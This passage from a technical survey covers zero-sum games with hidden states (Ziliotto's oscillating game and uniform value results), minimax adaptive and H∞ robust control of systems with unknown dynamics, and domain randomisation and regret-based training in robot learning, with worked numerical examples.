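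If the adversary also picks the matrix, the agent can use the same target for both, and the best it can guarantee is the lowest value of $u$. In either case its policy does not depend on the length of the game, so one policy is nearly optimal for all long horizons.

### Ziliotto's game

In 1986 Jean-François Mertens conjectured that every finite zero-sum game has a limit value, even if the players see the state and each other's actions only imperfectly. Ziliotto (2013) disproved this in *Zero-sum repeated games*, published in the *Annals of Probability* in 2016, with a seven-state game. The players take turns, see each other's actions and the payoffs, and share the same information about the state.

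The game has two rooms. The agent's reward is 0 per step in the first room, where only the agent acts, and 1 per step in the second, where only the adversary acts. Each player therefore wants to leave the room it controls. Each room has a hidden position that determines whether leaving is safe. Leaving safely moves the game to the other room. Leaving at the wrong moment moves the game permanently to a final state, where the agent's reward is 0 per step if the agent left and 1 per step if the adversary left.

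When play enters a room, an immediate attempt to leave is certain to fail. The player in control can wait, and each wait produces one of two public signals with equal probability. A bad signal resets the risk of failure to 1. In the agent's room, each good signal halves the risk, so after $n$ good signals in a row the risk is $2^{-n}$. Getting $n$ in a row takes $2^{n+1}-2$ waits on average. The adversary's room has an extra hidden position, so its risk falls by a factor of four at every second consecutive good signal. The adversary needs as many waits on average as the agent to reach a risk of 1/16, but it can never choose a risk of 1/8.

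Leaving at risk $r$ has two costs, the risk itself and the wait, which uses up about $2\lambda/r$ of the total weight on future rewards. The combined cost is about

$$r+\frac{2\lambda}{r},$$

which is lowest at $r=\sqrt{2\lambda}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A risk twice or half the ideal raises the cost to $2.5\sqrt{2\lambda}$.

If λ is small, the game can pass between the rooms many times. Each exit by the agent assigns a share $c_1$ of the remaining weight to a payoff of 0, and each exit by the adversary assigns a share $c_2$ to a payoff of 1. The value is therefore about $c_2/(c_1+c_2)$.

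When $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is 1/16, 1/64 or another power of ¼, both players can choose the ideal risk. Their costs are equal and the value is close to ½. When $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is 1/32 or 1/128, only the agent can, and the value is close to 2.5/4.5, or 5/9. Ziliotto's exact formula gives these values for a game that starts as the adversary enters its room:

| $1/\lambda$ | Ideal risk | Agent's best risk | Adversary's best risk | Value $v_\lambda$ |
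|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.531 |
| 2,048 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 0.568 |
| 8,192 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0.508 |
| 32,768 | 1/128 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 0.559 |
| 131,072 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.502 |
| 524,288 | 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/1,024 | 0.556 |

The values in alternate rows approach ½ and 5/9, so $v_\lambda$ has no limit.

The average value over $n$ steps, $v_n$, also has no limit. Ziliotto first proved this for versions of the game in which the available risks are further apart, which makes the oscillation slower. He later proved that $v_n$ converges if and only if $v_\lambda$ does, so $v_n$ has no limit in the seven-state game either. The oscillation can also be much larger. *Limit value in stochastic games* (Renault, 2021) describes joint work with Ziliotto in which, for any ε above 0, they construct a hidden game with six states whose value keeps moving between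 at most about ε and at least about 1 − ε.

### Where the oscillation comes from

Sorin and Vigeral, in *Reversibility and Oscillations in Zero-Sum Discounted Stochastic Games*, trace this example and several others to a common structure. Each consists of two exit problems, where leaving one means entering the other. Each exit problem is well behaved by itself, because the loss from leaving goes to 0 as λ does. But the value of the combined game depends on the ratio of the two losses, which may not converge.

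For the average value to have no limit, the players must also be able to return to an earlier situation. In Ziliotto's game, a bad signal restores the original uncertainty, and each successful exit leads to the other room. In Aumann and Maschler's game, the matrix never changes, so anything the adversary reveals about it remains known.

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the values of finite games with a visible state converge, so they cannot oscillate like this. The values and optimal stationary strategies satisfy a finite list of polynomial inequalities. For small λ, the value is therefore a convergent series in some fractional power of λ, which has a limit at λ = 0. In one of Renault's examples, the value is $v_\lambda=1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$, which tends to 1. When the state is hidden, there are infinitely many possible beliefs about it, so this argument no longer applies.

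### What survives at a fixed discount factor

A planner can still solve Ziliotto's game for a given γ. The players always share the same belief, and Ziliotto notes that $v_\lambda$ is the unique solution of a Bellman equation over beliefs. Both players also have optimal deterministic strategies that depend only on the belief. Value iteration converges, but cutting the error a hundredfold could take about 2,400 iterations when $1/\lambda$ is 512 and 2.4 million when it is 524,288.

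The planner can no longer choose one policy for all long horizons. An agent that leaves at a risk of 1/16 plays optimally when $1/\lambda=512$. If it keeps that policy when $1/\lambda=524{,}288$, it gets 0.072 instead of 0.556, because it makes so many risky exits. No policy, however elaborate, can guarantee more than ½ at every long horizon, because the value keeps returning towards ½. By the same reasoning, no adversary strategy can hold the agent below 5/9 at every long horizon.

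Ziliotto gives a five-state version in which the adversary knows the state, the agent does not, and both see past actions. Its discounted values still have no limit as γ approaches 1. Horák and colleagues proved that value iteration over beliefs converges for each fixed γ in one-sided games like this one.

Even when a limit value exists, one policy may not work for all long horizons. Sorin's *New Approaches and Recent Advances in Two-Person Zero-Sum* describes a game known as the Big Match. At each step the agent either continues or stops. If it continues, it earns 0 when the adversary plays left and 1 when the adversary plays right. If it stops, it earns the same amount at every step from then on, which is 1 if the adversary played left at the step when it stopped and 0 if the adversary played right. The value is ½ for every discount factor and every number of steps. An agent that sees the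 adversary's moves can guarantee nearly ½ at all long horizons with one policy.

If the agent does not see those moves, no single policy can guarantee a long-run average above 0. The policy fixes in advance how likely the agent is to stop at each step. The adversary can play right until the probability that the agent stops later is close to 0. If the agent stops during this period, it gets 0 from then on. After this period the adversary plays left, and an agent that is still continuing gets 0 at each step. In a long enough game, the average is close to 0.

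Whether a limit value exists can also depend on the length of each step. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) gives an example in which the players receive public signals about the state. The game has no limit value when each step lasts one unit of time, but it has one when the steps also shrink toward zero. This cannot happen when both players see the state.

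### Games with a limit value

A uniform value is a limit value that each player can secure, to within any chosen error, with one strategy for all long horizons. Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that finite games with a visible state have a uniform value. Aumann and Maschler's games also have one. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) reports that they still do if the matrix changes over time according to a Markov chain that neither player controls. If the matrix is fixed and each player has private information, a limit value still exists, but a uniform value may not.

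Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite POMDP also has a uniform value. A limit value therefore exists when nature picks one model from a finite list and then does nothing more. In that case, the robust value is the POMDP's value at the worst starting belief, and since the POMDP's values converge uniformly over beliefs, their minimum also converges. For example, a pendulum with an unknown but fixed mass has a limit value if there are finitely many positions, pushes and possible masses.

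The difficulty arises when the adversary keeps acting. Renault (2011), in *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller*, proves that a uniform value exists if one player is fully informed and alone controls how the state changes. The result covers an adversary that switches between payoff matrices, but not one that changes a pendulum's mass, because the agent's pushes also change the state.

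*Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (Ziliotto, 2021) proves that a limit value exists when the players' private information concerns a fixed parameter and the visible state can change only once. If only one player has private information, that player can secure the limit at all long horizons. The same paper conjectures that this holds much more generally, if both players see the rest of the state and the hidden part never returns to a value it has left. This condition would cover a rod that only wears down but not a friction coefficient that drifts up and down.

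*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players see all actions and signals but not the state, and in which their uncertainty keeps returning to the same point. Its condition requires that, for every $\epsilon>0$, there are a number of steps $m$ and a probability $\delta>0$ such that, for any pair of strategies, there is a belief $\bar b$ that the players come close to from any starting belief. Specifically, their belief after $m$ steps is within $\epsilon$ of $\bar b$ with probability at least $\delta$. Ziliotto's game violates this condition because it has two final states, and a player who starts in one never comes to believe that the game is in the other.

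Under this condition, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a uniform value exists and is the same for every starting belief. An algorithm can approximate it by rounding beliefs to a finite grid, provided it can compute $m$ and δ for each ε. The regular return to nearby beliefs keeps rounding errors from building up here, though rounding can make other methods oscillate. The condition holds, for example, if every combination of next state and signal has positive probability after every state and pair of actions. It also holds in games without signals where a long enough sequence of actions brings any two starting beliefs together. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) had already established these results for that class. A natural extension of the class to games with signals is too broad, because it includes a variant of Ziliotto's game that has no uniform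 value.

A uniform value may be impossible to compute even when it exists. For games that satisfy the condition of Chatterjee and colleagues, it is undecidable whether the value exceeds a given threshold. For POMDPs in general, even approximating the long-run average is undecidable. Approximation is possible for revealing POMDPs, whose observations sometimes disclose the state exactly, but *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

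## Robust control of systems with unknown dynamics

Control engineers often work without a discount factor too. They want a machine's state to stay bounded forever, and they judge a design by how far disturbances can push that state. Their name for the agent is a controller, and it minimises a cost instead of maximising a return. A very small problem of this kind with a hidden parameter is

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+w_t,$$

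where $x$ is the state, $u$ the controller's input and $w$ a disturbance. The controller sees $x$ and knows $a$, but $b$ may be +1 or −1, as if someone might have wired the motor backwards. The adversary picks $b$ once and picks $w_t$ at every step.

### A motor that may be wired backwards

Suppose the controller uses a fixed linear rule $u=-kx$. The state then follows $x_{t+1}=(a-bk)x_t+w_t$, which is stable only if $|a-bk|<1$. For one $k$ to work with both signs, $|a-k|$ and $|a+k|$ must both be below 1. But

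$$2|a|=|(a-k)+(a+k)|\le|a-k|+|a+k|<2,$$

so this is impossible when $|a|\ge1$.

Adding memory to a fixed linear rule does not help. Stability then requires all roots of $(z-a)d(z)+b\,n(z)$ to lie inside the unit circle, where the polynomials $d$ and $n$ describe the controller. If this held for both signs of $b$, the two resulting polynomials would have the same sign at $z=a$, because they have the same degree and leading coefficient and no roots that far from the origin. But their values there are $n(a)$ and $-n(a)$, so no single controller of this kind can stabilize the system for both signs of $b$.

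A controller that infers $b$ can succeed. After each step it computes $x_t-ax_{t-1}$, which equals $bu_{t-1}+w_{t-1}$. It estimates $b$ as 1 if this has the same sign as $u_{t-1}$, and as −1 otherwise. It then chooses the input that would cancel $ax_t$ if the estimate were correct. For example, with $a=2$, $b=-1$, $x_0=10$ and no disturbance, a controller that first guesses $b=1$ applies −20, and the state jumps to 40 instead of 0. The difference $40-20=20$ has the opposite sign from the input, so the controller changes its estimate to −1 and applies 80, which brings the state to 0.

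Disturbances can cause a wrong inference, but only when the state is small. Suppose $|w_t|\le1$ and $x_0=0$. After a correct inference, $|x_{t+1}|=|w_t|\le1$. An inference is wrong only if the last disturbance opposed the effect of the last input and was at least as large, which implies $|ax_{t-1}|\le1$. Checking both signs shows that $|x_t|\le1$ too. The wrong input doubles $ax_t$ instead of cancelling it, so $|x_{t+1}|\le2|a|+1$, and this bound holds at all times.

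A controller could also alternate between $u=-ax$ and $u=ax$. One of the two cancels $ax$ whatever $b$ is, so the state never exceeds $2|a|+1$ here either. This rule is linear but changes with time, so the proof above does not rule it out. However, it never identifies $b$ and so uses the wrong input at every second step. If $b$ is known, a controller can hold the state at $x_{t+1}=w_t$.

### Disturbances as an adversary

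Robust control, in the form known as H∞ control, asks for a bound on the gain from disturbances to errors:

$$\sum_t\big(x_t^2+u_t^2\big)\le\gamma^2\sum_t w_t^2\quad\text{for every disturbance, starting from }x_0=0.$$

In this section γ is the gain, not a discount factor. A book by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard treats the problem as a game in which the controller minimises $\sum(x_t^2+u_t^2-\gamma^2w_t^2)$ and an adversary chooses the disturbances $w_t$ to maximise it. The disturbances can be any size, but each one subtracts $\gamma^2w_t^2$ from the sum. If the game has a finite value, the controller can guarantee the gain γ.

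Suppose $b=1$ is known and $a=2$. The value after $k$ rounds of value iteration is $p_kx^2$, with $p_1=1$ and

$$p_{k+1}=1+\frac{4}{1+1/p_k-1/\gamma^2},$$

as long as $p_k<\gamma^2$. With $\gamma^2=6$ the estimates run 1, 3.18, 4.49, 4.79 and so on, converging to about 4.85. With $\gamma^2=4$ the third estimate is 4.79. A unit of disturbance then costs the adversary 4 but raises the later cost by more than that, so the value is infinite. The dividing line is $\gamma=\sqrt5$, or about 2.24.

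Without a discount factor this update need not be a contraction. But the estimates never decrease, so they converge exactly when they are bounded.

### An information state in place of a belief

Often the controller measures only an output $y_t=h(x_t)+v_t$, where $v$ is measurement noise. James and Baras (1995), in *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems*, solve the resulting game with an information state. For each state $x$ the system might now be in, it records the worst total cost of any history that ends in $x$ and fits the data, after subtracting what the adversary paid for disturbances and noise. If the state follows $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)+w_t$ and $c$ is the cost per step, the update is

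$$I_{t+1}(x')=\max_x\Big\{I_t(x)+c(x,u_t)-\gamma^2\big(|x'-f(x,u_t)|^2+|y_t-h(x)|^2\big)\Big\}.$$

This update takes a maximum over past states, so the information state keeps only the worst case, and computing it does not require knowing how the adversary chooses disturbances. The agent with a hidden mass needed that knowledge because Bayes' rule sums probabilities, which made its belief depend on the adversary's unknown strategy. The controller always knows $I_t$, so it again plays a game with a visible state, in which the adversary picks the next output.

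The unknown sign $b$ can be part of the hidden state. Take $a=2$, $x_0=1$ and $u_0=-2$, and suppose the next state is 3. The disturbance was then 3 if $b=1$ and −1 if $b=-1$. The squares are 9 and 1, so in the information state the worst cost is $8\gamma^2$ lower under $b=1$ than under $b=-1$. A Bayesian who started with equal odds on both signs and assumed normal noise with variance 1 would now favour $b=-1$ by $e^4 \approx 55$ to 1. With variance 9, the odds would be only 1.6 to 1.

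Unlike a belief, an information state depends on the cost function and on γ, so a designer who changes either has to recompute it. James and Baras describe their controller as "intrinsically infinite dimensional" because in general it stores a whole function of $x$. For a linear system with quadratic costs, however, the function is an upside-down parabola, and its centre and height are enough to describe it at each step.

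In *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, Baras and James (1997) solve both a stochastic problem with a risk-averse controller and a game with an information state, for systems with finitely many states.

### Optimal for the model, with no margin for error

A controller can be fragile even when its state estimate is excellent. LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control assumes a linear system, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Its optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to compute the mean of its belief about the state, then acts as if that mean were the true state.

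If the controller has access to the full state, it tolerates large errors in the model. For example, the system stays stable even if the strength of the motor falls by half or rises without limit. Whether a similar guarantee holds with a Kalman filter remained an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is none.

Doyle gives a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one output. The designer chooses a weight $q$ on state errors and assumes a level $s$ of random disturbance, while the input weight and the sensor noise are fixed at 1. The controller's gain is $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and the filter's gain is $d=2+\sqrt{4+s}$. The system is unstable if the motor's actual strength exceeds its modeled strength by a fraction greater than $1/(fd)$. This margin is 5.6% when $q=s=1$ and about 0.01% when $q=s=10{,}000$, and it approaches zero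 as $q$ and $s$ grow.

Each of these controllers is optimal for its own model. The filter predicts how the state will respond to the input, so a motor slightly stronger than the model assumes makes every prediction slightly wrong, and high gains amplify the error. The filter's belief about the state is exact if the model is correct, and the cost function does not penalise the controller for relying on that belief.

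### Minimax adaptive control

Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, puts the unknown model into the game itself. The system is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, where $x$, $u$ and $w$ may be vectors. The controller sees $x$ but knows only that the pair $(A,B)$ is on a finite list. It minimises

$$\sup_{w,A,B,N}\;\sum_{t=0}^{N}\big(|x_t|_Q^2+|u_t|_R^2-\gamma^2|w_t|^2\big),$$

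where $|x|_Q^2$ and $|u|_R^2$ are weighted sums of squares. The adversary chooses the model once, the disturbances throughout, and the time $N$ at which to stop counting.

The controller has to remember its data, but it can compress them. If $(A,B)$ is the true model, the past disturbances were $x_{\tau+1}-Ax_\tau-Bu_\tau$. The sum of their squares depends on the history only through sums of products of the entries of $x_{\tau+1}$, $x_\tau$ and $u_\tau$. Rantzer stacks $-x_{\tau+1}$, $x_\tau$ and $u_\tau$ into one column $m_\tau$ for each step and collects the sums in a matrix:

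$$Z_t=m_0m_0^\top+m_1m_1^\top+\dots+m_{t-1}m_{t-1}^\top.$$

For the scalar system, $Z_t$ contains six distinct numbers, however long the game has lasted. The controller can use them to compute $D_{A,B}(Z)$, the amount of disturbance required for each model to explain the data.

The pair $(x,Z)$ then serves as the state of a game in which nothing is hidden. Instead of a disturbance, the adversary picks the next state $v$, and the unknown model matters only when it settles its bill for disturbances at the end. With $Z^+$ for the updated matrix, the Bellman operator is

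$$(FV)(x,Z)=\min_u\max_v\big\{|x|_Q^2+|u|_R^2+V(v,Z^+)\big\}.$$

Value iteration starts from $V_0=-\gamma^2\min_{A,B}D_{A,B}(Z)$, and its estimates never decrease. Rantzer proves that the game has a finite value exactly when these estimates stay bounded, and that they then converge to that value.

Computing this limit is usually too hard, because $V$ is a function of many variables. But a designer who only wants a guarantee can look for any function $\bar V\ge V_0$ and any control rule that satisfy the Bellman inequality

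$$F_{\text{rule}}\bar V\le\bar V,$$

where $F_{\text{rule}}$ is the operator with the minimum over $u$ replaced by the rule's choice. The rule then costs at most $\bar V(x_0,0)$. (Two of the printed theorems reverse the inequality, but the proof uses it in this direction.)

Rantzer's rule picks the model that needs the least disturbance to explain the data and applies a linear feedback designed for it. For the motor this means adding up $(x_{\tau+1}-ax_\tau)u_\tau$ over all past steps, not just the last one, and assuming $b=1$ if the sum is positive. Take a cost of $x^2$ with a negligible penalty on $u$. The rule $u=\pm Kx$ guarantees the gain γ if there are numbers $P<T<\gamma^2$ with

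$$P\ge1+\frac{(a-K)^2}{1/P-1/\gamma^2},\qquad T\ge1+\frac{(a+K)^2}{1/P-1/\gamma^2},\qquad T\ge1-\gamma^2K^2+\frac{a^2}{1/T-1/\gamma^2}.$$

The first condition applies when the controller has the right sign, the second when it uses the wrong sign for a step, and the third when the data do not determine the sign. In the third case, the two models' predictions differ by $2Kx$, so whatever the next state is, at least one model requires a disturbance to account for it. The term $-\gamma^2K^2$ represents the benefit to the controller of what it learns this way.

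With $a=K=1$ and $\gamma^2=10$, the values $P=1$ and $T=5.5$ meet all three conditions, whose right-hand sides are 1, 5.44 and 3.22. The rule therefore guarantees a gain of at most $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. For longer lists of models, Rantzer's theorem requires one matrix $P_{ij}$ for every pair of models and a similar inequality for every combination of two models and a feedback rule. Once the feedback rules are fixed, standard software can search for suitable matrices. If it finds none, the designer has to try a larger $\gamma$, and the search may miss the smallest $\gamma$ that would work.

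Rantzer's worked example is a double integrator, in which the input changes the speed and the speed changes the position. The sign of the input is again unknown, and no fixed linear controller can stabilise both cases. The adaptive rule stabilises both with $\gamma=19$. If the system starts at rest at position 1, the rule guarantees a cost of at most 75.2, while the corresponding bound with a known sign is 6.3.

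In one simulation, Rantzer reversed the sign after ten steps. The controller recovered, but took longer than it had to learn the original sign, because $Z$ still held ten steps of evidence for that sign. The guarantee assumes that the adversary never changes the model, so it doesn't cover this test.

The worst disturbance for this controller grows exponentially. It keeps the current state so large compared with past data that the controller can never determine the sign with confidence.

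### Noisy measurements

Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2022), in *Learning-Enabled Robust Control with Noisy Measurements*, study the same motor, but the controller receives only $y_t=x_t+v_t$. They run one H∞ observer for each sign. Each observer computes an estimate $\hat x$ and a past cost $l$, which are the centre and height of the parabola in the information state. A controller guarantees the gain γ if and only if every model's past cost stays at or below zero for all possible measurements. It can achieve this using only the observers and the latest measurement.

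Their controller assumes the sign with the higher past cost. For $a=1$, their conditions guarantee a gain of about 3.64 from disturbances and noise together.

*Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) extends the method to any finite list of linear systems and proves that value iteration converges if and only if it is bounded. The Bellman operator may have several fixed points, and the value of the game is the smallest one above the starting estimate. In a discounted problem, the contraction argument would guarantee a single fixed point.

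One of Kjellqvist and Rantzer's test problems shows why a controller may have to wait before it evaluates a model. Two systems respond almost identically to a single push at first, with initial responses of 1.01 and 0.99. The response of the first system then rises by about 0.02 per step, while that of the second falls by the same amount and changes sign after 50 steps. Their controller chooses a model only at regular intervals and keeps the corresponding feedback in between.

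### Exact answers, and whether to explore

For the motor, Glenn Vinnicombe showed in 2004 that an adaptive controller can achieve a gain of $|a|+\sqrt{1+a^2}$, and conjectured that no controller can do better. Rantzer (2025) proves the conjecture in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*. With $a=1$, the smallest achievable gain is 2.41, well below the 3.16 certified above.

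The alternating rule, which learns nothing, also achieves this optimum. Over each pair of steps, the state is first $w$ and then $2aw+w'$, where $w'$ is the next disturbance. The largest possible ratio of $\sum x^2$ to $\sum w^2$ is the square of Vinnicombe's gain. Learning therefore doesn't improve the worst-case gain in this problem, because the worst disturbance prevents it. An adaptive controller does better than the alternating rule when disturbances are milder.

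Rantzer's optimal controller randomises when its data are inconclusive. With no data, it can choose $ax$ or $-ax$ with equal probability. Once the evidence for one model is strong enough, it treats that model as true. The theorem covers vector systems in which $A$ rotates or reflects the state and scales it by a known factor, and $B$ is the identity matrix up to an unknown sign. In simulations with 10 and 100 state variables, the controller needed almost exactly 10 and 100 steps, respectively, to bring the system in line with its target. Rantzer notes that two inequalities in the proof need further elaboration. They affect the claim that the controller achieves the optimum, but not the proof that no controller can do better.

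*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) replaces the finite list with a continuous range of vectors $B$, for systems with a known $A$ and a single input. In an example with a gain bound of 10, one direction of the state grows by 10% per step and the other halves. The simulation starts close to the shrinking direction, where the controller does nothing for three steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input once and quickly learns $B$.

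By contrast, Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, argues that deliberate exploration is a mistake. In his scalar system, $b=1$ is known, $a$ is a fixed unknown number between −Δ and Δ, and disturbances lie between −1 and 1. The controller tries to minimize the largest value of $|x|$, and Ho proves that the lowest bound it can guarantee is exactly $1+\Delta$. The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of $a$ that fit the data and cancels $ax$ as if $a$ were the midpoint.

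With Δ = 3, suppose the first disturbance moves the state from 0 to 1. This gives no information about $a$, so the midpoint is still 0 and the controller does nothing. If $a=3$ and the next disturbance is 1, the state reaches 4, the worst case. But a state of 4 is possible only if $a=3$, so the controller can now determine $a$ exactly. If the state had reached 2.5 instead, $a$ would have to lie between 1.5 and 3, and the next state could not exceed 2.875.

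If the adversary could choose a new $a$ at every step, no controller could keep the state bounded when Δ is 1 or more. The difference between static and dynamic uncertainty is therefore infinite here.

Ho presents this result as evidence that controllers facing large uncertainty should learn passively. That conclusion doesn't apply to the motor. In Ho's system, the controller can learn about $a$ whenever the state is away from zero, even if its input is zero. In the motor, the sign of $b$ has no effect until the controller acts, so the controller can't learn it passively. Ho also counts only the largest excursion, while Rantzer adds up squared errors, so under Rantzer's criterion a test that increases the error at first can still lower the total by reducing later errors.

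### Robustness with and without commitment

In the games so far, the adversary plans against the total cost from the first step to the last. Economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who study decision-makers with doubts about their own models, ask what happens if the adversary can reconsider as time passes. In *Robust estimation and control under commitment* (2005), both players commit to their plans at the start, which Hansen and Sargent describe as the usual assumption in robust control. *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* (2005) drops this assumption.

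A small example shows how the two can lead to different policies. A hidden state is "high" or "low" and never changes. The agent's model gives each a probability of ½, but nature may set the probability $p$ of "high" anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. At the first date the agent earns 3 if the state is high and 0 if it is low, but it does not see the payment. At the second date it may take a bet that loses 1 if the state is high and wins 1 if low.

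With commitment, nature chooses one $p$ to minimise the total. If the agent plans to bet, the total is $3p+(1-2p)=1+p$, which is at least 1.4. If it plans not to bet, the total is $3p$, which can be as low as 1.2. The agent therefore bets, because the bet pays off exactly when the first payment does not.

Without commitment, nature chooses again at the second date. The first payment is now in the past, so nature minimises only the value of the bet. It sets $p=0.6$, which makes the bet worth −0.2, so the agent declines.

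Nature's worst-case probability moves from 0.4 to 0.6 between the two dates, even though the agent has learned nothing. *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* identifies this kind of inconsistency in worst-case beliefs about hidden states and finds that it does not arise for quantities the agent observes. Hansen, Mayer and Sargent (2010), in *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems*, compare four versions of the game. The worst-case distributions over hidden states are inconsistent over time in three of them, while the fourth imposes consistency.

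The information state belongs to the game with commitment because it includes past costs. When the state and inputs are visible, as in Rantzer's problem with a finite list of models, these costs are the same under every model, so they don't affect which model looks worst. With noisy measurements, they depend on the hidden state, so a controller may act on a scenario that is bad mainly because of the costs it would already have incurred. Including past costs gives the best guarantee on total cost from the start of the run. A designer who cares only about future costs would have to leave out past costs, and could end up with a different controller.

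## Agents trained in simulators with hidden settings

Most engineers who train neural networks to control robots use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings at random during training in the hope of preparing the policy for the real machine. They vary masses, sizes and friction coefficients, or lighting and textures if the robot uses a camera. They rarely compute a worst case. As *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) explains, they usually draw new settings for every training episode, whereas the older scenario approach in robust control draws a list of settings once and keeps it.

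### An average in place of a worst case

Let ν be the distribution from which the designer draws ψ, and $V_\psi^\pi$ the return of policy π when the setting is ψ. Domain randomisation solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\psi\sim\nu}\big[V_\psi^\pi\big].$$

This problem has no adversary, and because the designer knows ν, it is an ordinary POMDP with ψ as a hidden part of the state. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) calls this a latent MDP. The best policy generally needs memory.

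An agent's average return is a poor guide to its return in the worst setting unless the agent can find out which setting it is in. Suppose the designer of the two-environment game fixes ψ for each episode and draws ψ = 1 in 60% of them. The best stationary policy always plays L, which earns 6 on average and guarantees 0. An agent with memory plays L first and then keeps to whichever action gives a reward. It earns 9.6 on average and guarantees 9, half a point below the best possible guarantee. Although training rewards only the average, an agent that identifies ψ after one step does almost as well as possible in both environments, so it gains little by sacrificing one for the other.

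The sim-to-real gap is the highest return any policy could achieve in the true setting, $V^*_\psi$, minus the trained policy's return there. Since $V^*_\psi$ does not depend on the trained policy, maximising the average return also minimises the average gap. The gap is never negative, so if its average is $g$, the gap at a setting with probability $\nu(\psi)$ is at most $g/\nu(\psi)$. This bound is weak when there are many settings. With 1,000 equally likely settings, an average gap of 0.1 allows a gap of 100 at one of them.

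Sharper bounds need further assumptions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) applies domain randomisation to a pole on a cart, and notes that all the bounds its authors know of assume, at a minimum, a finite set of actions. Those bounds therefore don't cover a motor that can apply any force within a range.

Training on a wider range of settings can also hurt performance. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomisation made a driving policy more robust but too cautious to perform at its best, and *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) describes experiments in which too much randomisation hindered transfer to the real robot. Part of this loss may come from a lack of memory. In the two-environment game, a stationary agent that does not know ψ loses half of its guarantee,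 while one with memory loses only 5%. Randomisation also cannot cover a difference that the designer did not think of, so *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) instead learns a correction to the simulator's predictions.

### Inferring the setting from recent motion

Peng and colleagues (2018) randomised the physics of a simulated robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. The recurrent policy transferred better to the real arm than memoryless ones. Chen and colleagues (2021) developed a theory for this in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They modelled the simulator as a set of MDPs, proved bounds on the sim-to-real gap, and argued that policies should depend on history.

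A recurrent network has to learn on its own to identify the setting. Another family of methods, which *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) surveys, estimates the setting explicitly. The best-known example is rapid motor adaptation, a three-step method that Kumar and colleagues (2021) developed for four-legged robots.

1. In the simulator, a policy learns to walk while receiving the state and a short code computed from the true settings.
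2. A second network learns to predict that code from the robot's recent states and actions.
3. On the real robot, where nobody knows the true settings, the prediction replaces the code.

The second network serves roughly as a belief, but it outputs a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Training also gives a policy no reward for testing anything if the policy always receives the true code, so it acts like the RockSample robot that planned as if it knew which rocks were good. This may matter little for a walking robot, since every step reveals something about the load and the ground.

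*GzDRL* (2026) compares training with and without randomisation on a task in which a four-rotor drone, or quadrotor, had to balance an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physical parameters. For the other, the simulator multiplied the mass, the inertia and the motors' response times by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and redrew the factors every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the policy trained with fixed parameters scored 439.89 ± 175.97, and the policy trained with randomisation scored 642.97 ± 232.07.

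The cause of this large difference is unclear. The fixed-parameter policy scored 427.98 during training, so it did no worse when the parameters varied. The score of the policy trained with randomised parameters rose from 398.45 in training to 642.97 in the test. Training scores are a poor baseline because they include exploration and early mistakes. Testing both policies at the default parameters would show whether randomisation specifically helped the policy handle varied parameters or made it better everywhere.

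This experiment did not vary memory, and Zouitine and colleagues' comparison of Stacked and vanilla agents gave mixed results.

### Choosing training settings by regret

Random draws waste training time on settings that are too easy or impossible. In unsupervised environment design, a second learner picks the settings, and the question is what it should aim for. If it is indifferent, it draws settings uniformly, which is domain randomisation, as *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) points out. It could also minimise the agent's return, like the adversaries in earlier sections, or maximise the agent's regret,

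$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\psi)=V^*_\psi-V^\pi_\psi,$$

which is the sim-to-real gap under another name.

Each of these three aims can have a different best policy. Suppose a robot can run, walk or crawl, and the floor is either dry or icy. The highest possible return is 13 on the dry floor and 4 on the icy one.

| Policy | Return on dry floor | Return on icy floor | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
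|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 13 | 0 | **6.5** | 0 | 4 |
| Walk | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | **3** |
| Crawl | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | **4** | 8 |

Crawling has the best worst case, but compared with walking it gives up 5 on the dry floor to gain 2 on the icy one. Minimax regret selects walking, which falls short of the best possible return by 3 on the dry floor and by 2 on the icy one. (If the robot may randomise, it can lower its largest expected regret to 2.4 by running one time in five and walking otherwise.)

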